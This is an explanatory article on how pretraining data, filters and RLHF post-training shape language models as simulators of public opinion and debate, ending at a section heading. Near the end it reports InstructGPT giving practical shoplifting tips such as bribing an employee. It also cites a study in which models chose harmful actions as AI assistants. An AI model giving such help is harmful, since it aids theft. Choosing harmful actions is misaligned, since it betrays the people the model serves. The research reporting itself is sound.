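# How training language models to avoid political and offensive speech affects their use as models of public discourse

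## Base models, tuned models and what they could represent

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, to produce a *base model*, which can continue almost any text. They then train it further to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant. This second stage is called *post-training*, and it produces a *tuned model*, also called an instruct, chat or post-trained model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on tuned models.

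Developers use post-training to make assistants that do not insult users or campaign for a party, which is an improvement for most purposes. But researchers also use language models in place of people, as survey respondents or as participants in simulated online debates, and people do insult each other and take sides. Whether post-training makes a model unsuitable for this research depends partly on how much of that speech it removes and partly on what the researcher wants the model to represent.

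### How a base model continues a text

During the first stage, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a public explanation of how ChatGPT is trained, gives the example "instead of turning left, she turned ___". Almost every writer would continue with "right". Writers would differ more over how to continue "The new immigration law is", since some would praise the law and others would attack it.

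Next-token training favors models that get these proportions right. Each prediction has a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Suppose 70 of every 100 writers continue with praise and 30 with criticism. A model that puts a probability of 0.7 on praise has an average loss of about 0.61 (in natural logarithms). A model that puts 0.99 on praise has an average loss of about 1.39, because its loss is about 4.6 each time a writer continues with criticism. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the 70/30 split. This is why Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, expect next-token training to make a model give each response about as often as the people behind the training text do. They don't expect this of post-training, because its objective doesn't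 favor matching those proportions.

Predicting text well also requires some model of who is writing it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, that continuing a forum thread means simulating its participants, with their goals, personalities and writing styles. In their example, a short story, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, for a job reference while he quietly pursues the same post. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the ending, in which David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, the model needs some representation of what each character wants.

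By default, a base model continues a request rather than answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that introduced the tuned model InstructGPT, shows this with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, the company's earlier base model, continued with requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old, which makes sense if the prompt comes from a list of exercises. InstructGPT started to explain that people went to the moon.

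Post-training turns a base model into a tuned model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described what became its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Paid labelers write example answers and rank the model's attempts. The model learns to imitate the examples, and then to produce answers that people rank highly. Later recipes may add training against a written specification of the assistant's character, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) notes. OpenAI says the purpose of the second stage is to "narrow down system behavior".

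### Many voices and one voice

No single speaker stands behind a base model's text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe such a model as a mixture over speakers, which one can write as a sum over all possible speakers z:

p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(u | c, z)

Here c is the conversation so far, u is a possible next remark, and z is the speaker's state (beliefs, mood and goals). The training text never labels z, so the model has to infer it from the context. Generating a remark then amounts to sampling a plausible speaker, then sampling something that speaker would write. If a thread opens with a complaint about a bus strike, a hundred samples of the next comment should include some from stranded commuters, some from drivers on the picket line and some from people who are only there to start a fight.

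Post-training weakens the link between context and speaker. Developers want a model to give much the same reply to the same prompt, in one consistent tone. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes the example answers used in training as curated to be polished, structured and appealing to raters. In the formula, the personality in z largely stops depending on c, so the same assistant replies whether the thread is about bus strikes or divorce.

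Kang and colleagues compared people, base models and tuned models in a travel-planning exercise where one participant has a private list of preferences and the other opens by asking how they are doing. The human participant answered that they were alright, thanks. In the same role, the base model wrote "I am doing great. Thanks." The tuned model wrote that it was good, that it was in town for the day, and that it would like COVID-friendly recommendations with outdoor seating. Across model families, tuned models included 2.8 to 6.6 preferences in an average message, while people and base models included about one. On a measure of overlap between two bodies of text, where 1 means statistically indistinguishable, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 against human writing from Reddit and from two collections of chatbot conversations, and tuned models scored much lower.

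The narrowing affects choices as well as style. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) put everyday dilemmas to 25 models and to people. Even when people split about evenly between two courses of action, repeated answers from a single model usually agreed more than 90 percent of the time.

Post-training evidently changes which answers a model favors, as well as concentrating probability on fewer of them. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how much probability each model gave to the responses that people actually made. Base models did better than their tuned counterparts in almost every pairing. The average gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation for instruction-tuned models, though in Alibaba's Qwen family it grew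 from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The tuned models' single best guesses also matched people's responses less often than the base models' did, which would not have happened if tuning had only made the models more consistent in giving the answers they already favored.

Base models are still imperfect models of the public. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compared models with people on survey vignettes, found that tuned models varied less than people did. It also found that base models gave far more invalid answers and that their responses were brittle, so some of their variety is noise. Kang and colleagues add that base models sometimes wander off the subject, lose track of a speaker's intentions over a long conversation, and have trouble leaving out facts that an ordinary speaker would not know. A base model's mixture of views also reflects the people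 who wrote its training text, in proportion to how much they wrote.

### Three meanings of "a model of public discourse"

"Public discourse" can refer to the text that people write. In this sense, a good model of a forum produces comments in the same proportions as its users do, including abuse, and someone who posts a hundred times counts a hundred times. The phrase can also refer to the opinions that a population holds, whether or not anyone writes them down. Each person then counts once, and an opinion poll is the natural standard for judging the model. A third meaning is the range of views worth hearing, which is what a citizen wants from a briefing on a contested law. How many people hold each view matters much less to that reader, and a vulgar statement of a view adds little to a civil one.

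Sorensen and colleagues say a model has *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer about as often as a stated population does. This definition covers both the text people write and the opinions they hold, though the population and the way of counting differ. The paper lists as a limitation that such a model will voice a harmful opinion as often as the population does. But a study of hostility in a forum needs this behavior, so a model trained never to be hostile is unsuitable for it.

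*Overton pluralism* fits the briefing. It is named after the Overton window, a political-science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model has it if it sets out all the reasonable answers to a question, where "reasonable" means that the evidence for an answer is suggestive but inconclusive or that a significant part of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and deciding badly creates false balance. A tuned model could in principle do this well without ever speaking as any of the people whose views it describes. Sorensen and colleagues think post-training may even encourage Overton pluralism to the extent that users like it, although people's preference for assertive answers works against it.

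*Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a particular viewpoint on request. On its own it is not a model of public discourse in any of the senses above, but researchers need it to simulate debates between participants with assigned views. Given a broad label such as "conservative", the model may produce a stereotype that misses the disagreements among actual conservatives.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of this literature, put one question to all three tests: should the city expand car-free streets? For Overton pluralism, the answer should cover expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. For steerable pluralism, a model told to give priority to people with limited mobility should reason coherently from that priority. For distributional pluralism, if 50, 30 and 20 percent of residents favor the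 respective options, the model's answers should split the same way. They write this last requirement as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y is one possible answer and g is the reference group, such as the adults of a country or the users of a forum. P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y, P_H is the share of people in the group who give it, and the vertical bar means "given". The sign is "approximately equal" partly because nobody knows P_H exactly; it comes from a sample. The symbol that authors most often leave vague is g, and without it the claim that a model "represents the public" is impossible to check. A national average and the answers of the over-65s are different targets even when they come from the same survey.

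Sorensen and colleagues tested their expectation about post-training on this kind of target. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance (0 for identical distributions) between models' and Americans' answers to international survey questions. The distance was 0.37 for the base version of Meta's Llama 2 13B and 0.53 for the tuned version. The tuned model was also further from people's answers in almost every other pair they tried. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where they could not confirm that the supposed base model was untuned.

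### Emulation and estimation

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) names two ways to get P_M from a model. In *emulation*, the model answers as one person at a time, and the researcher combines the answers into a distribution. In *estimation*, the researcher asks the model what share of the population would give each answer.

Their prompts differed by task and by type of model. To emulate a survey participant with a base model, they wrote the start of an interview transcript in which the interviewer asks how the participant would describe their household's financial situation, and left the reply blank. To get a Democrat's reply, they added an earlier exchange in which the participant identifies as a Democrat. They generated 100 replies to each question and had a second language model match each reply to one of the survey's options, which worked for 79 to 87 percent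 of the base models' replies. For tuned models, they replaced the transcript with an instruction to simulate a survey participant. For estimation, they asked tuned models for percentages adding up to 100 and gave base models a half-written list of probabilities to complete.

A tuned model can thus report that a tenth of the public holds some view and still never express it when playing a member of that public. Grief-Albert and colleagues found base models better at emulation and tuned models generally better at estimation. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) likewise found that models asked for a distribution kept roughly the human spread, while simulated individuals lost much of it. A pollster may need only an estimate, but a simulated debate needs emulation because the participants have to say something. Wu and Bodhwani warn against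 treating the percentages a model states and the answers sampled from it as interchangeable evidence.

### Measuring the match

Suppose a survey question has four evenly spaced answers, ordered from strong support to strong opposition, and the public splits 40/30/20/10 percent across them. Model A always gives the first answer. Model B varies its answers but reverses the public's split, giving 10/20/30/40.

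| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | | |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 |

*Total variation distance* is the share of answers that would have to change for one distribution to match the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |P_H(y) − P_M(y)|. For Model A, that is half of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.6. For Model B, it is half of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.4.

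*Wasserstein distance* also counts how far the answers would have to move. For Model A to match the public, 30 percent of its answers must move one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three, so its distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0. In general, the distance for ordered answers is the sum of the gaps between running totals. After the first, second and third answers, the public's totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, while Model B's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so Model B's distance is also 1.0.

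*Dispersion retention* is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) uses it to test models on the World Values Survey. In this example, people's answers have a standard deviation of one step. Model A's answers do not vary, so its retention is 0. The ratio measures only spread, so Model B, whose answers also have a standard deviation of one step, gets a perfect 1 even though it chose one of the two supportive answers only 30 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people.

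Scoring a model by how often it matches individual respondents can be worse still. Model A would match 40 percent of people, and Model B, which draws its answers at random, would match only 20 percent. In real data, Ziaei found that always giving each question's most common answer matched 52.6 percent of respondents, level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Always giving the most common answer in each country matched 63.2 percent, more than any model in the test, even though it produced no spread within a country. Too much spread is also an error. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had too much, with a retention of 1.22, while a version with supervised instruction tuning had a retention of 0.59 and an accuracy less than a point higher.

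For this reason *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests built on behavioral science, reports the spread of answers as well as the error in the average. It examined the spread for general-purpose models near the top of its rankings. Their answers had only 0.53 to 0.70 of the human standard deviation, even though the leading models predicted the average comparatively well. In the worked example, the averages would show that both models are wrong, since each is a full human standard deviation from the public's average, in opposite directions.

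Even a total variation distance of zero can mislead if the reference group is too coarse. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one 80 percent in favor of a proposal and the other 20 percent. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions matches the overall 50/50 split, but its distance within each group is 0.6. A small distance can also hide a missing opinion. If people split 70/20/10 over three answers and the model splits 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer that one person in ten gave.

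## Whose speech a base model learns

A base model learns the proportions of its training text, so it can mirror public discourse only if that text does. The two can differ because some people write far more than others, crawlers miss some sites, filters discard most of what crawlers collect, and developers decide how often to repeat the rest. Many developers don't publish their training data, so most of the evidence comes from open corpora (large, public collections of text).

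### Who writes, and on which sites

Open corpora usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has scanned the web regularly since 2008. Much of it has nothing to do with public debate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and ranked their domains by how prominently other sites link to them. In August 2026, about 70 percent of pages were on the least-linked domains, whose owners include a Louisville dog-walking service, a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor. A model learns nothing about the immigration debate from a roofer who has strong views on immigration but writes online only about roofs.

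Geography skews the collection too. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, an English corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 web crawl. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent of the pages. India hosted 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 percent, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where the author lives, but that imprecision is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

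Developers have often added sources they consider better than the average web page, and these have their own skews. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that 1 percent of the domains in an open copy of that collection supplied 75 percent of its documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. Reddit users chose this text, much of which journalists wrote. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit users were male, 43 percent called themselves liberal, and 19 percent called themselves conservative.

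### What the filters remove

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much web text developers can discard before training. Its developers started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Rules against spam, adult sites, garbled pages and languages other than English removed 84.6 percent. Removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final training mix, or one in 80 of the originals.

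Much of the loss from removing duplicates does no harm to a study of opinion, because repeated crawls of the same page don't represent additional opinions. But if thousands of people post the same petition on their own sites, removing duplicates leaves roughly one copy, and the corpus no longer shows how many people posted it.

Other filters remove pages that contain unwanted words or come from unwanted sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, which the dataset's developers applied before processing the text of any page. C4's creators discarded every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. This removed about 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary and found that the mainly sexual groups held only 31 percent of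 the sample. Other groups concerned medicine, law and politics.

The list also removed some people's English far more often than others'. Using a dialect model trained on tweets, Dodge and colleagues estimated that it removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. Although the list was meant to filter out pornography, it was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a hand-checked sample of removed pages, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage, a subject of political debate.

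Quality filters keep pages that resemble chosen examples of good writing. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 compared web pages with books, Wikipedia and the Reddit-linked collection. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas had higher scores, though each effect was small. A doubling of local home values, for example, was associated with a score one point higher. All the school and area characteristics together explained 14 percent of the variation between schools.

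The same filter gave similar scores to news outlets with good and bad records for accuracy. It seems to have kept plenty of political argument, especially in the impersonal style of a newspaper, whether or not it was true. Such text is a poor basis for simulating a forum, where people mostly write in the first person and address each other directly.

Newer filters often rely on a tuned model's ratings. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes the open corpus FineWeb-Edu, which contains 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier labeled educational. The classifier was trained on ratings from a tuned Llama 3 model. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia could raise its score enough to pass such a filter. DCLM, another open corpus, has more conversational writing than FineWeb-Edu, so the choice of corpus matters for anyone who wants a model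 of conversation.

Filtering for toxicity (rude, disrespectful or hateful language) has a more direct effect on hostile speech. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile, an open corpus drawn from 22 sources. They scored each document from 0 to 1 with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. Removing documents that scored above 0.9 left 95 percent of C4, and removing those above 0.3 left 61 percent. The models trained on the most strictly filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognizing toxic text, even after further training on that task. The best results at recognizing it came from training on data with the least toxic documents removed.

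Choices about pretraining data can therefore make a model less useful for simulating or detecting abuse, even before post-training begins. Removing text other than forum posts can also have this effect. Taking books out of the Pile lowered a combined measure of toxic output by 6.2 percent, while taking out its social sources, about 1 percent of the data, barely changed it. Quality filters, however, made toxic output more common. These models had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the effects may differ in size in today's much larger models.

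### How developers weight what is left

Base models trained on web text can differ widely in how much conversation they learn from. Forums, social media and other dialogue made up 50 percent of the training text for Google's PaLM and 2 percent for Meta's first LLaMA, according to the source breakdown that Longpre and colleagues compiled.

Developers rarely choose such weights to match a population. For Olmo 3, they sorted web pages into 24 topics, trained many tiny models on different mixtures, and used the results to predict which mixture would lead to the best scores on a set of benchmark tasks. That mixture had a much larger share of science and software pages than the web does. Within each topic, they repeated the pages that a quality classifier scored highly. In the report's illustration, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. The final mix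 was 76 percent web pages, 14 percent academic documents and 7 percent code, and most of the rest was mathematics.

These decisions also affect the political content, though less obviously. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from four open corpora, leaving out code and mathematics. They had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" also covering documents that had no political content. The second row of the table is the text for *midtraining*, a short late stage of pretraining on selected material.

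| Corpus | Base model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolma 3 Dolmino (midtraining) | Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, and the true gap may be larger, because the labeling method identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles in a news test set but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. Heavy filtering does not seem to be the main cause of the imbalance, since the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is lower in Olmo 3's heavily processed data than in RefinedWeb or the Pile. But the corpora also differ in their sources and dates, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of filtering.

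The ratio counts documents rather than people, so it does not show how far the corpora differ from the opinions of any population. Measuring that would require surveying the population on the same issues. Ceron and colleagues found that the positions of Olmo 3's base model on eight policy issues correlated strongly with those in its training text, but a correlation over eight issues cannot establish that the text caused the model's positions.

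### Assistant text before post-training

Some of the text that a base model learns from is now written by AI. After correcting for errors in automatic detection, Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from close to zero before 2022. The share was 32.8 percent among English-only pages and under 6 percent on American government sites. A base model trained on a new crawl will therefore learn partly from the output of tuned models, including its polite style.

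Olmo 3's crawls end in December 2024, when the same estimates imply a share of about 11 percent. The share in its training text may be lower, because the crawls go back many years. However, the quality classifier could have raised it. The classifier's examples of good text included chatbot conversations and explanations from a Reddit forum, so it may have given extra weight to pages that read like a chatbot's answers.

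Developers also add such text deliberately. *Olmo 3* reports that its developers kept instructions and question-and-answer data out of the main stage but used them in midtraining. Sources labeled as synthetic make up about 58 percent of that 100-billion-token mix. Most of this is mathematics, code and quiz questions, but 6 percent is instruction data, including examples written for tuning an earlier assistant. The developers joined the messages with blank lines so they look like ordinary text. Another 6 percent started as posts and comments from academic Reddit forums, which GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice questions that keep the information but not the conversation.

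The midtraining pool for the previous generation, OLMo 2, also included instruction data, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists at 17 billion tokens. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that nobody outside the companies can rule out that Llama and Mistral base models were trained on other models' output. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean alternative. Comparing a recent base model with its tuned version therefore measures what post-training adds to a model already trained on some assistant text, and may understate the full effect of training models to talk like assistants.

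### One question in three kinds of document

A base model would not have a single opinion even if we knew exactly what was in its training corpus, because it has to infer what kind of document it is continuing, much as it infers who is speaking. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes this for a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit. Its formula has the same form as the earlier one for speakers, with the kind of source in place of the speaker z. A few sentences that sound like Reddit can raise the probability of that source and put the model into what the paper calls "Reddit mode".

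To find out what opinion a base model produces on capping rent increases, a researcher has to put the question inside a document. A forum post might read "Landlord just put my rent up 18%. Should the city cap this?", with a reply about to begin. A newspaper editorial might discuss Tuesday's council vote and break off after "This newspaper believes". In a survey interview transcript, the interviewer might ask whether the respondent favors or opposes a cap, with the answer left blank.

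Suppose that 80 percent of the relevant forum replies in the training text support a cap, as do 30 percent of editorials and 55 percent of interview answers. The middle columns below show the probability the model assigns to each kind of source, given the prompt.

| Prompt | Forum | Editorial | Interview | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 76% |
| Editorial | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 34% |
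| Survey interview | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 55% |

The first result is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.55, or about 0.76. The model moves from clear support to clear opposition without any change in its training, and each answer is a reasonable prediction for its document. Averaging the three answers in proportion to the corpus would not give a truer view, because those proportions depend on what developers collected, dropped and repeated.

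Details in a real prompt can also change the replies expected within the same forum. The 18 percent increase, for example, might draw sympathy that a 2 percent increase would not. Survey transcripts may also be scarce in web text, so the model may have to draw on other kinds of writing. When a researcher reports a base model's opinion, the full prompt is therefore part of the result. Developers can make the source explicit by putting each page's web address before its text during training, as in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). This makes the output easier to steer toward a chosen source, but it doesn't determine which source represents the public.

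### Whether a skewed sample can still hold most views

A defender of base models can accept all these skews and still argue that a corpus is usable if it contains the relevant views, even in the wrong proportions. Pollsters routinely correct samples with too many graduates by giving the other respondents more weight. Similarly, a researcher could prompt a base model for each group separately and combine the answers using census figures.

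The size of the corpora supports this reply. If about 2 percent of Olmo 3's web documents lean right, that is tens of millions of documents. According to *Olmix* (2026), DCLM contains 611 billion tokens on politics, more than on entertainment or health. Dodge and colleagues found African American English in only 0.07 percent of C4's pages after filtering, but that is still about 250,000 pages.

A small share of the training text can also have a large effect when the prompt concerns the same subject. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with text about AI systems. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose, as an AI assistant, between acceptable and harmful actions. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI, about 1 percent of the training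 text, cut this to 9 percent. It also cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. However, they had written thousands of documents per scenario for the first set of questions, far more than most minority opinions are likely to have.

However, weighting can't restore what is missing. A pollster's correction works if the non-graduates in the sample resemble those outside it. People who post about politics may differ from those who never do, even within the same age group and party. Filters can also change how a group is represented without removing it entirely. The pages in African American English that remain in C4 are the ones without any word on its blocklist. Counting left and right documents won't reveal these problems, since a corpus may contain a million conservative columns on taxes but very little from conservatives who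 don't write columns.

A better test would start outside the corpus, with the reasons that randomly chosen survey respondents give in their own words. Researchers could search the filtered corpus for each reason, then measure how much probability a base model gives to the respondents' sentences when the prompt describes each speaker accurately. If one group's sentences were much less probable than another's, after allowing for length and subject, the model would be missing either that group's views or its way of expressing them. Repeating the test on models trained with and without a given filter would show whether the filter was responsible. A model that passed could express these views, but researchers would still need the survey to know how many people hold each one.

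## How InstructGPT was trained and what it did to sensitive speech

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and far fewer people decide what it contains. To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI used three sets of prompts, about 77,000 in total, and a team of about 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model mainly to do what users asked, and some users ask for offensive text. They also asked their labelers to notice political and offensive speech, so the common description of InstructGPT as a model trained to avoid such speech is only partly accurate.

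### Three sets of prompts

Most of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT on an OpenAI web page. Labelers wrote the rest, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 instructions before a model could follow them. The table shows the prompts used at each training stage.

| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer to each prompt |
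| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of several model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text it predicts is now the labelers' example answers.

Little of this material concerned politics or abuse. Nearly half of the customers' prompts in the ranking data asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Labelers marked 6.9 percent of the ranked training prompts as sensitive and 7.7 percent as requests for opinionated content, compared with 0.9 and 8.6 percent in the SFT set. These figures are approximate because the categories changed during the project and labelers did not apply all of them to every prompt. If 0.9 percent holds for the whole SFT set, it contained about 115 human-written answers to sensitive prompts.

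### The reward model

Writing a good answer takes longer than choosing between two, so OpenAI collected rankings on a larger scale. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine answers. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one prompt supplied 6 to 36 comparisons.

OpenAI used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a language model with 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single score. Its loss is

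loss(θ) = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler preferred, y_l is the answer the labeler ranked lower, and r_θ is the score from a reward model with parameters θ. E sums the comparisons for each prompt and averages over prompts. The fraction in front gives each prompt equal weight, however many answers the labeler ranked.

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73 percent chance that a labeler will prefer it. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler did prefer it and 1.31 if not. Training reduces the loss, which pushes the scores toward the order that labelers chose.

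The scores also reflect how divided the labelers were. If 60 percent of labelers prefer one kind of answer to another, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

A ranking doesn't record the labeler's reasons. If a labeler ranks a mild answer about rent control above a sarcastic one, the labeler may have disliked the second answer's sarcasm, its opinion or its length. The reward model can infer the reason only from other rankings, so it may learn the wrong one and apply it to subjects that the labelers rarely saw.

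### The training objective

In the last stage, the model receives a customer's prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model. An algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training a model this way, against a reward model fitted to people's choices, is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

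objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_RL(x)]

The symbol φ stands for the parameters of the model being trained. π_RL(y | x) is the probability this model gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability the model gave it after supervised fine-tuning. The first average runs over customers' prompts x and the model's own answers y to them. The second runs over passages x from GPT-3's original training text.

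The term with β is the *KL penalty*, named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If training makes an answer ten times as probable as it was after supervised fine-tuning, the penalty for that answer is 0.02 × log(10), or about 0.05 points. The 60/40 split above corresponds to a difference of 0.41 points, so the reward for matching even a modest majority of labelers can be many times larger than the penalty. This is one reason tuned models give less varied answers.

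The term with γ rewards the model for continuing to predict text from GPT-3's training data. OpenAI added it because models trained without it became worse at tasks such as reading comprehension and translation. Raising β to 100 times its usual value did not fix this, but mixing in the original text mostly did. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the version with this term, with γ set to 27.8. That version was therefore still trained partly as a base model, and Ouyang and colleagues note that training on the original text could bring back undesirable behavior found in it.

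### Where politics and offense came in

OpenAI wanted labelers who would recognize sensitive content, which the researchers defined as "anything that could elicit strong negative feelings", including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental and political material. Candidates flagged such content in prompts and answers that the researchers had already labeled. They also ranked model answers, wrote replies to sensitive prompts and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. These were soft cutoffs, and the researchers used their judgment to make the final choice.

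Political and toxic content thus shared a category, but a labeler could flag a forceful political answer and still rank it first. The ranking test may have shaped the model more, because it selected labelers whose preferences already resembled the researchers'.

Labelers also filled in a form about each answer. Besides a quality score from 1 to 7, it asked whether the answer

- expressed an opinion or a moral judgment,
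- denigrated a protected class,
- contained sexual or violent content,
- was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

The reward model's loss uses only the rankings, so these marks did not enter it directly. They may still have affected the rankings, because the labeling interface asked people to assess the answers one at a time before ranking them. A labeler who has just ticked "expresses moral judgment" may be more inclined to rank that answer lower.

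Labelers judged InstructGPT's answers more appropriate for a customer assistant than GPT-3's. Opinions, moral judgments and denigration were too rare in the customer data to reveal a significant difference between the models, so the study provides no evidence that InstructGPT expressed fewer opinions than GPT-3. But the customer-assistant standard leaves little room for ordinary political argument, such as a forum user calling a minister a liar.

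The explicit rules against offensive language appear in the instructions for the final evaluation, when labelers judged the finished models. Under those instructions, abusive, threatening or offensive language counts as harmful, as does denigrating members of certain groups. Labelers were told that truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. For borderline cases, the suggested question was "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant".

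### Training put helpfulness first

When the same company collected its training data, it told labelers to do the opposite and put helpfulness before truthfulness and harmlessness. Under that rule, a labeler should have ranked a good insulting limerick about a senator above a polite refusal if a customer had asked for one. Labelers also considered biased and toxic language, guided by their instructions and their own judgment, but they were not supposed to let it outweigh the request.

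Ouyang and colleagues explain that whether a text is harmful depends on how it is used. Abusive comments from a chatbot could hurt someone, but the same comments could help a developer train a system to detect abuse. Early in the project, the researchers asked labelers whether each output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much guessing about what customers would do with the text.

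OpenAI left refusals to later work, and worried that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. Without that training, InstructGPT answered a question about how to shoplift from a grocery store with practical tips, such as befriending or bribing an employee. GPT-3 had continued the same prompt with more questions, including one about getting away with murder.

### Toxicity with and without instructions

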